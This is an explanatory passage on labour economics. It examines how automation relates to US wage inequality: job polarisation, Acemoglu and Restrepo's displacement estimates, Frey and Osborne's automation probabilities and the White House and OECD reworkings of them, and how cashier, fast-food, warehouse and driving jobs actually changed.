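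In *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) made a broader case against job polarisation as an explanation of US wage inequality, partly on the basis of timing. According to a summary by CEPR, a Washington research centre, middle-wage occupations had been losing ground to high-wage ones almost continuously since the 1950s. Pay rose quickly for nearly everyone until the 1970s, then began to rise slowly and unequally. Because the trend in occupations did not change at that point, it cannot easily explain the change in pay.

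The other argument concerns the years after 2000, when low-wage occupations grew quickly but their pay did badly. The Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn’t Present in the United States* notes that a later paper by Autor showed the best-paid workers doing better than those in the middle, who did better than those at the bottom. Pay for the lowest tenth fell. Mishel and his co-authors conclude that policy widened the pay gap more than technology did.

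The timing of the job losses is a strong argument against treating polarization as the main cause of American wage inequality, but a much weaker argument that computers did not affect routine workers. Autor, Levy and Murnane found that routine work was still increasing in the 1960s and declined only in the following decades, so the earlier losses in middle-wage occupations probably had other causes. Employment in an occupation can also grow while its pay falls, as it did among the inventory clerks described earlier, especially if people who have lost better jobs are competing for the work.

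### Robots and the pay of less educated workers

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated how industrial robots affected US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, comparing people by education and by where they lived. An area counted as more exposed if it had many workers in industries, such as car making, where robots were spreading fast. To avoid mistaking the effects of a local slump for those of robots, they used the spread of robots in European industries to predict their spread in American ones.

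"Robots and Jobs", a study of US labor markets from 1990 to 2007, estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.4 percentage points and pay by about 0.8%, compared with less exposed areas. The estimated national effects are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. The losses fell mainly on production workers and people without degrees. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers over those years, so the national effect was small, though the effect was severe in some manufacturing towns.

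Mishel and Bivens (2017), in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, responded to an earlier version of this work. They accepted that robots might harm particular places, but argued that the estimated effect was too small to explain national trends and that estimating national losses from local ones relied on unrealistic assumptions. The second objection is hard to dismiss, because comparing areas shows only that one did worse than another, and the national estimate depends on a model of how the areas trade.

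Robots are only one kind of automation. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and birthplace. They then estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over, by adding up for every industry

(share of the group's pay from the industry) × (how concentrated the group is in the industry's routine jobs) × (fall in labour's share of the industry's income due to automation)

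Acemoglu and Restrepo measure how much automation displaced each group of workers by adding up the contributions of different industries. Suppose a group earns half its pay in one industry, its members are twice as likely as the average worker there to have a routine job, and automation has cut labour's share of the industry's income by 10%. That industry adds 0.5 × 2 × 10%, or 10%, to the group's displacement. Groups with more displacement had much worse pay growth between 1980 and 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure to this displacement. They estimate that automation cut real wages by 8.8% for men who had not finished high school and by 2.3% for women who had not.

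ITIF (2021), a think tank that studies technology policy, replied that automation had been faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality was falling. Productivity growth was mostly slow after 1981, while unions weakened and the minimum wage stagnated. Acemoglu and Restrepo can answer part of this. So-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity little, would explain the slow growth, and stronger reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, would explain the better outcome of the earlier decades. They also found that displacement was still linked to pay after they accounted for the decline of unions. However, labour's share of an industry's income can also fall because workers have lost bargaining power. This is difficult to separate from the effect of machines, particularly when employers use the threat of automation in wage talks, so their estimate of automation's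 effect may include some of the effect of weaker unions.

### Middle-paid jobs and less educated people

Job polarization seems to concentrate losses in middle-wage occupations, while Acemoglu and Restrepo find the largest losses among people with the least schooling. Both can be right, because the first pattern groups losses by occupation and the second by workers' education.

In a hypothetical group of 100 workers without degrees, 40 have factory or clerical jobs at $20 an hour and 60 have service jobs at $12. Machines then displace 15 of the 40, and all 15 find service jobs.

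| | Before | After the move | If service pay then falls by $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and clerical jobs | 40 at $20 | 25 at $20 | 25 at $20 |
| Service jobs | 60 at $12 | 75 at $12 | 75 at $11 |
| Average hourly pay | $15.20 | $14.00 | $13.25 |

Average pay falls by 8%, although neither hourly rate has changed. Grouping workers by occupation shows fewer middle-wage jobs and a quarter more low-wage jobs, while grouping them by education shows lower average pay for people without degrees. If competition from the newcomers then lowers service pay to $11 an hour, the 60 people who already worked in services also lose income, even though machines took over none of their work.

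American data fit this account fairly well. In *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2017), Guido Matias Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that young and middle-aged men with little education accounted for much of the fall in routine manual work, and women with a middling level of education for much of the fall in routine office work. Both groups became more likely to work in low-paid services and more likely to have no job. According to David Autor's *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* (2019), middle-paid occupations employed about 43% of workers without degrees in 1980 and 29% in 2016, and most of the difference went to low-paid occupations. Graduates who left middle-paid occupations mostly moved into higher-paid ones.

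The jobs that disappeared were often the best that less educated people could get. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that employers gain most by automating jobs that pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere, as unionised assembly-line jobs often did. Within the groups most affected by automation, they found the heaviest losses among the better-paid members. Low pay gave service workers some protection from automation, as the earlier cost example suggests, but they still had to compete with people who had lost better jobs.

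Such competition may also help explain Goos and Manning's puzzle. They reasoned that workers would not move towards jobs whose relative pay was falling, but a former machine operator may have had no choice, because factories were not hiring at the old wage. The clerks who kept their jobs may also have been the more skilled, as in bookkeeping, which would have held up average pay in middle-wage jobs even as opportunities declined.

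Many of those who "moved down" had never held a routine job. In *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2020), Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues tracked movements into and out of work and found that routine employment fell largely because fewer people without a job were taking routine jobs. A school-leaver who would have gone into a factory in 1975 might have started in a restaurant in 2005. That person had not lost a job, so a scheme for displaced workers would not have helped.

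## The forecasts of 2013 to 2019 that low-wage jobs would go first

The restaurant, shop and care jobs that took in many workers without degrees after 1980 had been fairly safe from computers, because no programmer could write down the rules for tasks such as carrying plates through a crowded room. In *The Future of Employment*, released in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne argued that this safety was ending. With machine learning, software finds patterns in large amounts of data, so nobody has to state the rules. Google announced in 2010 that it had self-driving cars, six years after Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, two of the economists behind the routine-task model, wrote that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic.

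Frey and Osborne concluded that job polarization would stop and that computers would now mainly replace people in low-wage and low-skill jobs. The White House and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, both built on their estimates. The argument in those years that low-wage jobs would go first therefore depends heavily on how Frey and Osborne made their estimates.

### From 70 judgements to 702 probabilities

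Frey and Osborne started from expert opinion because firms had hardly begun to use the new technology, so there were no job losses to measure. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read official descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if machines could do the job and 0 if not. An occupation got a 1 only if, given enough data, someone could specify every task well enough for the best existing computer-controlled equipment to perform it. They allowed for employers making tasks simpler, and labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. The 37 occupations that got a 1 included cashiers, dishwashers, taxi drivers, accountants and loan officers, and the 33 that got a 0 included surgeons, chief executives, plumbers, childcare workers and waiters.

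Frey and Osborne then identified three kinds of work that engineers still found difficult, which they called bottlenecks. Perception and manipulation means recognising and handling irregular objects, often in cluttered places. Creative intelligence means producing ideas that are both new and valuable. Social intelligence covers negotiating, persuading and caring for people. To measure the bottlenecks, they took nine ratings from O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. Most of these ratings describe what level of an ability the job demands. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

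A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier extended the labels to the other 632 occupations. It gives every occupation a score, f, and assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. The assumed correlation between two occupations' scores is

exp(−D² / 2ℓ²)

where D is the distance between their two sets of ratings and ℓ controls how quickly the resemblance fades. If D equals ℓ, the correlation is 0.61, and at three times that distance it is 0.01. A second formula turns the score into a probability:

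P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2.75 gives 0.94. An occupation that resembles none of the labelled ones gets a probability near 0.5.

Frey and Osborne tested the method by fitting it to half of the labels and predicting the other half, and repeated this a hundred times with different halves. On average it scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. A simpler method, which did not allow the ratings to interact, scored 0.827.

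The final list runs from recreational therapists, at 0.003, to telemarketers, at 0.99. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 0.7 and low-risk if it was below 0.3. The occupations on the list employed 138 million Americans in 2010. About 47% of them, or 65 million people, worked in high-risk occupations, 19% in medium-risk ones and 33% in low-risk ones.

### Why low-wage work came out first

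Frey and Osborne kept the equation of the routine-task model, in which computers can simply replace routine workers, but applied it to all labour that no bottleneck protects. That category included much of the low-paid service work that the older model had treated as safe. Robot prices were also falling by about 10% a year. A general-purpose robot called Baxter cost $22,000, roughly a year's full-time pay at $10 an hour, and a worker could teach it a simple movement by guiding its arms. Employers could sometimes avoid the hard part of a task. Warehouse robots did not need to recognise their surroundings if someone put bar-code stickers on the floor, and builders could move work from muddy sites into factories.

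Frey and Osborne expected machines to first replace most workers in transport, office support and production, along with many in sales, services and construction. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and dexterity. Management, science, teaching and the arts would come last because they depend on creative and social intelligence. Since these fields pay well and employ many graduates, the estimated probability of automation fell steeply as pay and education rose. Frey and Osborne warned that low-skill workers would have to move into creative and social work and would need new skills to do it.

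The average ratings in each risk group show where this pattern came from.

| Rating (0 to 100) | Low-risk occupations | Medium-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
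| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |

High-risk occupations required more manual dexterity, on average, than low-risk ones, so dexterity cannot have protected many jobs in these results, although it was supposed to be a bottleneck to automation. The creative and social ratings separate the groups much better and tend to be high in well-paid work. The low-wage-first result therefore depends largely on an assumption that software would not soon be able to produce original ideas or persuasive language. That was reasonable in 2013, when chatbots still failed to pass as human in annual contests. But the order could be very different if writing were automated before cleaning.

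Frey and Osborne wrote that software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable, yet they gave applications software developers only a 0.04 probability of automation. Their estimates also include many exceptions to the pattern of low-paid jobs being at greater risk. Accountants and budget analysts (both 0.94), loan officers (0.98) and insurance underwriters (0.99) all ranked near the top for risk. Childcare workers (0.08), hand packers (0.38) and home health aides (0.39) were at much lower risk despite their low pay.

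### How medians became shares of jobs

The White House Council of Economic Advisers combined this list with 2010 wages to calculate the median probabilities of automation quoted at the start of the first section. The medians were 0.83 for occupations paying under $20 an hour, 0.31 for those paying $20 to $40 and 0.04 for those paying over $40. The council published them in February 2016 in *Technology and Innovation*, and they became the best-known numbers for the case that low-wage jobs would go first.

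Ten months later the Executive Office of the President presented the same three numbers as shares of jobs rather than median probabilities. Its report on AI, which also set out plans for training and income support, stated that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31% and 4% in the better-paid groups. The chart's title described shares of jobs with a high probability of automation, but its axis label still read "median probability".

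A median probability and a share of jobs can be far apart, as five low-paid occupations from Frey and Osborne's list show.

| Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Childcare workers | 0.08 |
| Janitors and cleaners | 0.66 |
| Institution and cafeteria cooks | 0.83 |
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 |
| Cashiers | 0.97 |

The median probability is 0.83, but the average is 0.69 and only three of the five occupations (60%) are above the high-risk threshold of 0.7. If childcare workers and janitors had both scored 0.75, all five would be high-risk and the median would still be 0.83. The share of jobs at high risk would differ from the share of occupations, because shops employ far more cashiers than cafeterias employ cooks.

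A rough calculation shows that the restated figure cannot be right if "under pressure" means high-risk. The median American wage in 2010 was about $16, so 60% is probably a low estimate of the share of jobs in occupations paying under $20 an hour. Even at that share, if 83% of those jobs were high-risk, they would make up 50% of all employment. Frey and Osborne put only 47% of employment across all pay levels at high risk. The median of 0.04 for the best-paid occupations shows only that at least half of them had a probability of 0.04 or less, so nearly half could have been high-risk.

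Correcting the mistake does not change the order of the three pay groups, but it makes the contrast between them less certain. Anyone planning support for a particular number of workers would need the shares, which neither White House document gives.

### The OECD's smaller numbers

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) started with Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities but objected to giving everyone in an occupation the same one, because people in the same occupation, such as accountants or cashiers, do not all do the same work. They used an OECD survey in which workers reported how often they did tasks such as selling, training others or using their hands.

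The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each American in it might belong to any of several occupations on Frey and Osborne's list. Arntz and colleagues first matched each person to the automation probabilities of all those occupations. They then fitted an equation that predicted the probability from the person's tasks, education, income and other characteristics. They gave more weight to whichever of the person's possible probabilities was closest to the prediction, refitted the equation, and repeated these steps until the weights stopped changing. Finally, they applied the equation to workers in 20 other countries.

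"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) estimated that only 9% of American jobs had at least a 70% probability of being automated, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%. The average across all 21 countries studied was also 9%, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria. The paper attributes its lower estimate to the fact that people in supposedly high-risk occupations often do things that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne's list gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but in an American survey only 24% of them worked without either group work or face-to-face contact. Only 4% of retail salespeople did, though their probability on the list was 92%.

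This is a good reason to doubt that whole occupations will disappear, but contact with customers does not always protect a job. Frey and Osborne had already pointed out that self-service machines replace cashiers even though cashiers deal with people face to face. Shoppers want to pay and leave, and the conversation is not essential. Frey and Osborne had also stated that their probabilities covered only full automation, not changes in the mix of tasks within an occupation.

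Part of the gap between 47% and 9% may also come from the statistical method. If a survey groups together two occupations with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15 and has too little detail to distinguish their members well, the equation will predict about 0.55 for both. Neither then passes the threshold, although the average risk is unchanged. In Austria the average probability was 43%, even though only 12% of jobs reached 70%. The second figure alone would make the risk to most Austrian workers look small.

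The OECD returned to the question in 2018. *Automation, skills use and training*, by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, used more detailed occupational categories and kept closer to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. Quintini's 2019 presentation of the same name explains that Canada's part of the survey recorded occupations in enough detail to find the ones that the experts had labelled. She and Nedelkoska worked out how the labels related to Canadian workers' tasks, then applied the result to other countries.

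Nedelkoska and Quintini put 14% of jobs in 32 countries at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 70%, and another 32% at a probability between 50% and 70%. The high-risk group amounted to over 66 million jobs, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). The high-risk share ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia. Quintini attributes about 70% of the differences between countries to different tasks within the same industries, and 30% to a different mix of industries. This is another reason not to apply an occupation's American probability to other countries.

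### Fewer jobs at risk, in the same order

Both OECD studies lowered the estimated number of jobs at risk but identified the same workers as most at risk. The Executive Office of the President broke down Arntz and colleagues' American results by education. Among workers who had not finished high school, 44% had highly automatable jobs. The figure was 19% for those with a high-school diploma, 1% for those with a bachelor's degree and zero for those with a graduate degree.

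Quintini reports that the risk of automation fell steadily as hourly pay rose, with no sign of extra risk for middle-skilled workers. This contradicts the idea that polarization would continue. She also found that young people were more at risk than any other age group, because many of them had student jobs or entry-level positions. Workers in fully automatable jobs received 30 hours less training a year than those in jobs that could not be automated, even though they were more likely to need new skills.

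These results support the low-wage-first case less than they appear to. Arntz and colleagues fitted their equation to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and Nedelkoska and Quintini used the same experts' labels. If the experts were wrong about which abilities machines would acquire first, all three studies would tend to get the order wrong. Arntz and colleagues also included education and income in their equation. Someone with little schooling could therefore get a higher predicted risk than a graduate who did the same tasks, even though a worker's schooling does not change how easy those tasks are to automate.

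Quintini herself warned that the estimated risk for workers at the low end might be too high. A likely reason is that the survey contains little about caring for people, a large part of some low-paid jobs. The Executive Office wrote that research "consistently finds" the threatened jobs among lower-paid and less educated workers, but it was relying partly on the same few judgements made in Oxford.

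In 2023, after language models had come into wide use, the consulting firm McKinsey reached a similar conclusion by another method. It estimated which American occupations would shrink by 2030 and concluded that the lowest earners were up to 14 times more likely than the highest earners to need a new occupation. This estimate does not depend on Frey and Osborne's labels, so it is separate evidence. But it includes occupations that shrink for reasons other than automation, such as when a shop needs fewer sales staff because customers buy online. McKinsey also expected AI to help many professionals work better more than it would replace them. If that is wrong, the difference between low and high earners could be much smaller. The ratio also does not show how many people would be affected, since it could mean 14% against 1% or 1.4% against 0.1%.

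### Doubts about the labels

The test on different halves of the data showed that the experts had been consistent, but it did not show whether they were right. If they all overestimated robots, the method would extend their mistake to hundreds of other occupations. The 70 labelled occupations were also the ones they found easiest to judge, so success on those is weak evidence about the other 632. Arntz and colleagues add that experts tend to overrate machines at work that calls for flexibility, judgement and common sense.

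Frey and Osborne argued that the nine ratings could correct individual mistakes in the labels. Six of the 70 labelled occupations received a final probability on the opposite side of 0.5 from their label. Surveyors, for example, were labelled 1 but received 0.38, while waiters were labelled 0 but received 0.94. It is unclear from the data whether the experts misjudged waiters or the ratings missed something important about waiting tables. More than two million Americans worked as waiters, so moving them to the other category would change the 47% figure by over a percentage point.

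Some similar occupations also had very different probabilities. Barbers had 0.80 and hairdressers 0.11. Personal care aides had 0.74, while home health aides, who do much of the same work, had 0.39. Errors this large make the figure for any one occupation a poor guide to whether its workers need help. Averages across hundreds of occupations are more reliable, but only as a summary of what the experts believed.

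The threshold of 0.7 was also a choice. Stock clerks (0.64), janitors (0.66), and maids and delivery drivers (both 0.69) were just below it. A threshold of 0.6 would have classified several million more low-paid workers as high risk.

### No costs and no dates

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines would be able to do "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not predicting how many jobs machines would actually replace, and they left out future wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance. But they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, which made the list easy to mistake for a forecast.

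They argued that wages would rise relative to the price of machines in the long run, making automation increasingly profitable. That may be true, but it does little to show which jobs go first. Leaving out costs also makes some low-paid occupations look more vulnerable than they are. Dishwashers had a probability of 0.77, but many of them work in small restaurants, where a robot, like the camera system in the bakery described earlier, may not be worth buying. Cashiers are less protected because large chains employ so many of them.

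Adoption can also be slow even when a technology is available. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which only 18% of German firms had heard of "Industrie 4.0", the government's programme for digitising industry, and only 4% had started or were about to start such a project. Ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes, can cause further delay.

These studies mostly estimate the largest value that d, the share of work that machines take over, might reach in the first section's formula, L = Q × (1 − d + r). They do not estimate Q, the change in output, or r, the new work for people. Arntz and colleagues cite research on Europe between 1999 and 2010 that found computerisation created 11.6 million more jobs than it destroyed, because cheaper products and higher incomes increased demand. An occupation could therefore grow even if it has a high probability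 of automation on Frey and Osborne's list.

Even the 47% figure is less alarming when compared with normal job turnover. The Executive Office of the President noted that shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6% of American jobs every three months, while other businesses usually create slightly more. If 47% of jobs disappeared at a steady rate over 20 years, the loss would be about 0.6% every three months, or a tenth of the usual rate. The comparison is reassuring only if the people affected can move into new jobs as easily as other workers do. The forecasts that low-wage jobs would go first give reason to doubt this, because the losses would fall mainly on people with little education, who would compete with one another for the remaining low-skill work.

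## What happened to the cashiers, drivers and other workers named in the forecasts

Frey and Osborne released their list in 2013, so it can now be compared with more than ten years of employment figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published one such comparison, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), in July 2026. It tracks employment and pay from 2019 to 2024 in 70 occupations from the list, sorted by Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

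| Risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change in employment | Occupations that shrank | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 | +21% |
| Low (under 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 | +22% |

The medians come from the changes that Broady and colleagues list for each occupation. On average, the low-risk group did best, as Frey and Osborne would have expected. The moderate-risk group shrank more than the high-risk group, but only because employment of fashion models, whom Frey and Osborne had given a 0.98 probability of automation, rose by 131%. Without fashion models, the high-risk average is about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average.

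One small occupation can do this because the averages give every occupation equal weight. The United States' roughly 1,000 dredge operators count as much as its more than 770,000 operators of forklifts and other industrial trucks. Prosthodontists, a small dental speciality that grew by 55%, similarly raise the low-risk average a good deal, even though half of the low-risk occupations lost jobs. Models also account for much of the high-risk group's lead in pay growth. Without them, the group's average increase is 23%, roughly the rise in consumer prices over the same five years.

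The choice of occupations is another limitation. Broady and colleagues started from the occupations that scored highest and lowest in a study of how people use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so the 70 occupations include no cashiers, truck drivers or fast-food workers, the people most often named in the debate. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period and disrupted hotels, travel and other in-person work much more than office work. Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused any of the changes.

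Employment changes varied widely among the high-risk occupations. Telemarketers, at the top of Frey and Osborne's list, lost 51% of their jobs, and switchboard operators lost 47%. Industrial truck operators had almost as high a probability of automation (0.93), but their employment grew by 28%. Excluding the occupation of model, the 13 high-risk occupations that mainly deal with customers or documents shrank by 13% on average, while the 22 that mainly involve physical work shrank by 2%. The list was therefore most accurate for clerical and telephone work, which the older routine-task model would also have identified, and least accurate for the manual work that was supposed to be newly at risk.

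### Ten years of manual and service jobs

Government surveys of employers provide data on some of the missing occupations. The table compares *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers May 2025. The cashier figures are for 2016 and 2025, and the 2025 count is slightly broader. The table lists occupations in order of pay at the start of the period.

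| Occupation | Median hourly pay at the start | Frey and Osborne's probability | Employed at the start | Employed, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | $9.70 | 0.97 | 3,541,000 | 3,106,000 | −12% |
| Hand packers | $10.10 | 0.38 | 713,000 | 560,000 | −21% |
| Production workers' helpers | $11.52 | 0.66 | 439,000 | 166,000 | −62% |
| Hand labourers and freight movers | $12.02 | 0.85 | 2,488,000 | 2,950,000 | +19% |
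| Packaging machine operators | $13.02 | 0.98 | 379,000 | 379,000 | 0% |
| Machine feeders | $14.15 | 0.93 | 100,000 | 42,000 | −58% |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | $14.35 | 0.69 | 827,000 | 983,000 | +19% |
| Industrial truck operators | $15.43 | 0.93 | 540,000 | 774,000 | +43% |
| Heavy truck drivers | $19.36 | 0.79 | 1,678,000 | 2,062,000 | +23% |

Frey and Osborne's probabilities are a poor guide to when these occupations would lose jobs. Hand packers had by far the lowest probability of the group but lost a fifth of their jobs over the ten years. Industrial truck operators had one of the highest, yet their employment grew more than three times as fast as the 13% growth across all occupations.

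Starting pay matches the changes in employment rather better. The three lowest-paid occupations in the table all shrank, and the three best-paid all grew. This supports the low-wage-first case, but only within a small selection of manual and service jobs, and automation may not be the cause. For instance, factories may have given some helpers other job titles. The pattern also does not hold outside the table. Home health and personal care aides are now the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million workers, and their pay is low. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports an official projection of another 847,300 such jobs by 2035 as the population ages.

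The median hourly wage rose by 41% for all occupations between 2015 and 2025, but by 61% for hand labourers and 73% for hand packers. If machines were reducing demand for low-paid workers, one would expect their pay to have risen more slowly than average. Employers had trouble filling low-paid jobs after the pandemic, and many states raised their minimum wages. Either could have hidden a modest effect of automation on pay more easily than a large one.

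### Cashiers and self-checkout

Cashiers are the strongest evidence for the forecasts. Self-checkout technology existed, large chains could spread its cost over thousands of shops, and cashier employment fell by more than 400,000 in nine years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers* projects a further loss of 200,600 jobs by 2035 and attributes this to self-checkout and online shopping.

Even so, the fall is small compared with the spread of self-checkout. About 38% of grocery lanes were self-checkout in 2025, though this figure is rough because it comes from a trade newsletter, PIA West's *Disappearing Jobs* (2026). Self-checkout automates less of a cashier's job than it appears to. The machine adds up the prices and takes the payment, which cash registers and card readers already largely did, and the shopper scans and bags the items without pay. Staff still check ages for alcohol, handle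 returns, help when a machine stops and watch for theft.

Many cashiers also work where a self-checkout machine would save little. Only 30% of them are in food shops, and 19% are at petrol stations, where one person may run the whole site. As in the bakery example, if a machine took over the till there, the owner would still need somebody to stock the shelves and unlock the door.

Most of the displacement has probably come through reduced hiring. The Bureau expects about 521,300 openings for cashiers every year, all to replace people who leave. With that much turnover, a net loss of some 20,000 jobs a year requires few dismissals. The people affected are mostly those who would have become cashiers and must look for other work, much like the school-leavers who no longer went into factories.

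Cashiers also rank first in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, partly because there are so many of them. The next four occupations are office jobs: general clerks, customer service representatives, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks. The Bureau projects that these four will lose about 498,000 jobs in total. Their median pay is between $44,770 and $50,670 a year, compared with $32,880 for cashiers. Office work also has the fastest percentage declines, at 34% for typists and 26% for data entry keyers, compared with 6% for cashiers. Whether low-wage work goes first in these projections therefore depends on whether occupations are ranked by the number of jobs lost or by the rate of decline.

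### Fast-food ordering and the minimum wage

Fast-food and counter workers, whose forecast probability of automation was 0.92, numbered 3.9 million in May 2025. Their average pay of $32,150 was the lowest among the ten largest occupations. Restaurants had introduced thousands of touch-screen kiosks and ordering apps, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Most new jobs*, in an edition since replaced, still projected 233,200 more of these workers between 2024 and 2034. The person who takes orders usually also assembles the food, hands it over and cleans up, and if a kiosk makes ordering quicker, there may be more food to assemble.

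Software that takes spoken orders at the drive-through has had a mixed record. In 2024, McDonald's ended a trial with IBM at more than 100 restaurants. Taco Bell had voice ordering at more than 500 sites by August 2025, when its technology chief told The Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use it. Voice ordering has improved since language models arrived, so these early difficulties are weak evidence of how long workers will keep taking orders.

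People often expect a higher minimum wage to speed up this kind of automation, as it did in the earlier cost example. In *People Versus Machines* (2018), Grace Lordan and David Neumark looked for this effect in American data from 1980 to 2015 on people with no more than a high-school education. They counted a job as automatable if it was in the most routine third of employment, and compared states and years with different minimum wages.

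A $1 increase in the minimum wage, in 2015 dollars, lowered the share of these workers' jobs that were automatable by 0.43 percentage points. Workers who had held automatable jobs also became more likely to be out of work. The effect was modest on average but larger for some groups, including older manufacturing workers, whom most minimum wage research ignores. The study's weakness is that it has no data on machines. Routine jobs could also decline after a wage increase because firms moved the work abroad or customers bought less.

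Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan narrowed the result in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2019). They found that low-wage jobs built on routine mental tasks, such as cashier work, declined after minimum wages rose, but low-wage manual jobs showed no similar fall. This difference fits the technology of the time, since shops could buy self-checkout machines but few machines could wash pans or mop floors in a restaurant. Growth in other low-wage work seems to have made up for much of the loss in routine jobs.

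The most direct evidence on kiosks comes from *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2022), for which Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda collected wages and prices from nearly every McDonald's in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Restaurants facing higher minimum wages did not install touch-screen ordering any faster, but raised prices by almost enough to cover the higher wages. A plausible explanation is that kiosks were already worth having at the old wage, so the chain installed them everywhere regardless of the local minimum wage. A higher minimum wage can change the timing only when a machine is close to breaking even.

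California's $20 minimum for large fast-food chains, which took effect in April 2024, was a much bigger increase. *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025) found that the state's fast-food employment fell by 2.7% relative to fast food elsewhere in the country, or by 3.2% after adjusting for earlier trends. Its median estimate is a loss of about 18,000 jobs. *Sectoral Wage-Setting in California* (Reich and Sosinskiy, 2024) found no loss. Neither study isolates the effect of automation. Together, these studies suggest that minimum wages can bring forward the automation of some routine low-paid work, but the effect is too small to determine which occupations are automated first.

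### Warehouses

Warehouses use many robots, but their employment has been rising. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Over the previous decade, the number of forklift drivers, hand labourers and freight movers in the country had grown by almost 700,000. In 2025, 2.8 million people also worked as stockers and order fillers. In the formula L = Q × (1 − d + r), Q rose fast because people were buying much more online. Workers also had to fetch and pack the goods for each parcel, which shoppers used to do themselves.

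Most of Amazon's robots carry shelves or parcels around areas the company has laid out for them, following markers on the floor as Frey and Osborne had described. This saves workers long walks, but they still do the reaching and grasping. Grasping is harder to automate because the goods vary so much in shape, weight and packaging, and are crammed together in fabric bins.

In 2025 Amazon engineers described a robot arm that uses cameras and force sensors to push items into crowded bins. It had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse at about the speed of a person. It mainly filled the high shelves, which are awkward for people, and left workers the items it could not handle. Because the robot handled ordinary stock in commercial operation, this is much better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but it covers only one task at a small number of sites.

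Internal Amazon documents suggest that the growth in warehouse jobs may not continue. In October 2025 Karen Weise reported in The New York Times that the company's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and over 600,000 by 2033, while sales doubled. This would save about 30 cents on each item. Amazon replied that the documents gave one team's view and did not represent its overall hiring plans. If the team is right, the displacement will consist of jobs that Amazon never advertises, and it will appear in employment figures only as slower growth.

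### Driverless taxis and trucks

The most prominent prediction was about driving. In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. For each occupation that consists mostly of driving, it multiplied the number of jobs by the share it thought automated vehicles could replace. The share was lower for drivers with other duties. School-bus drivers, for example, also look after children, and somebody would still have to do that on a self-driving bus.

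| Occupation | Jobs, 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,000 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special bus drivers | 506,000 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed drivers for ride-hailing apps | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
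| City and intercity bus drivers | 169,000 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |

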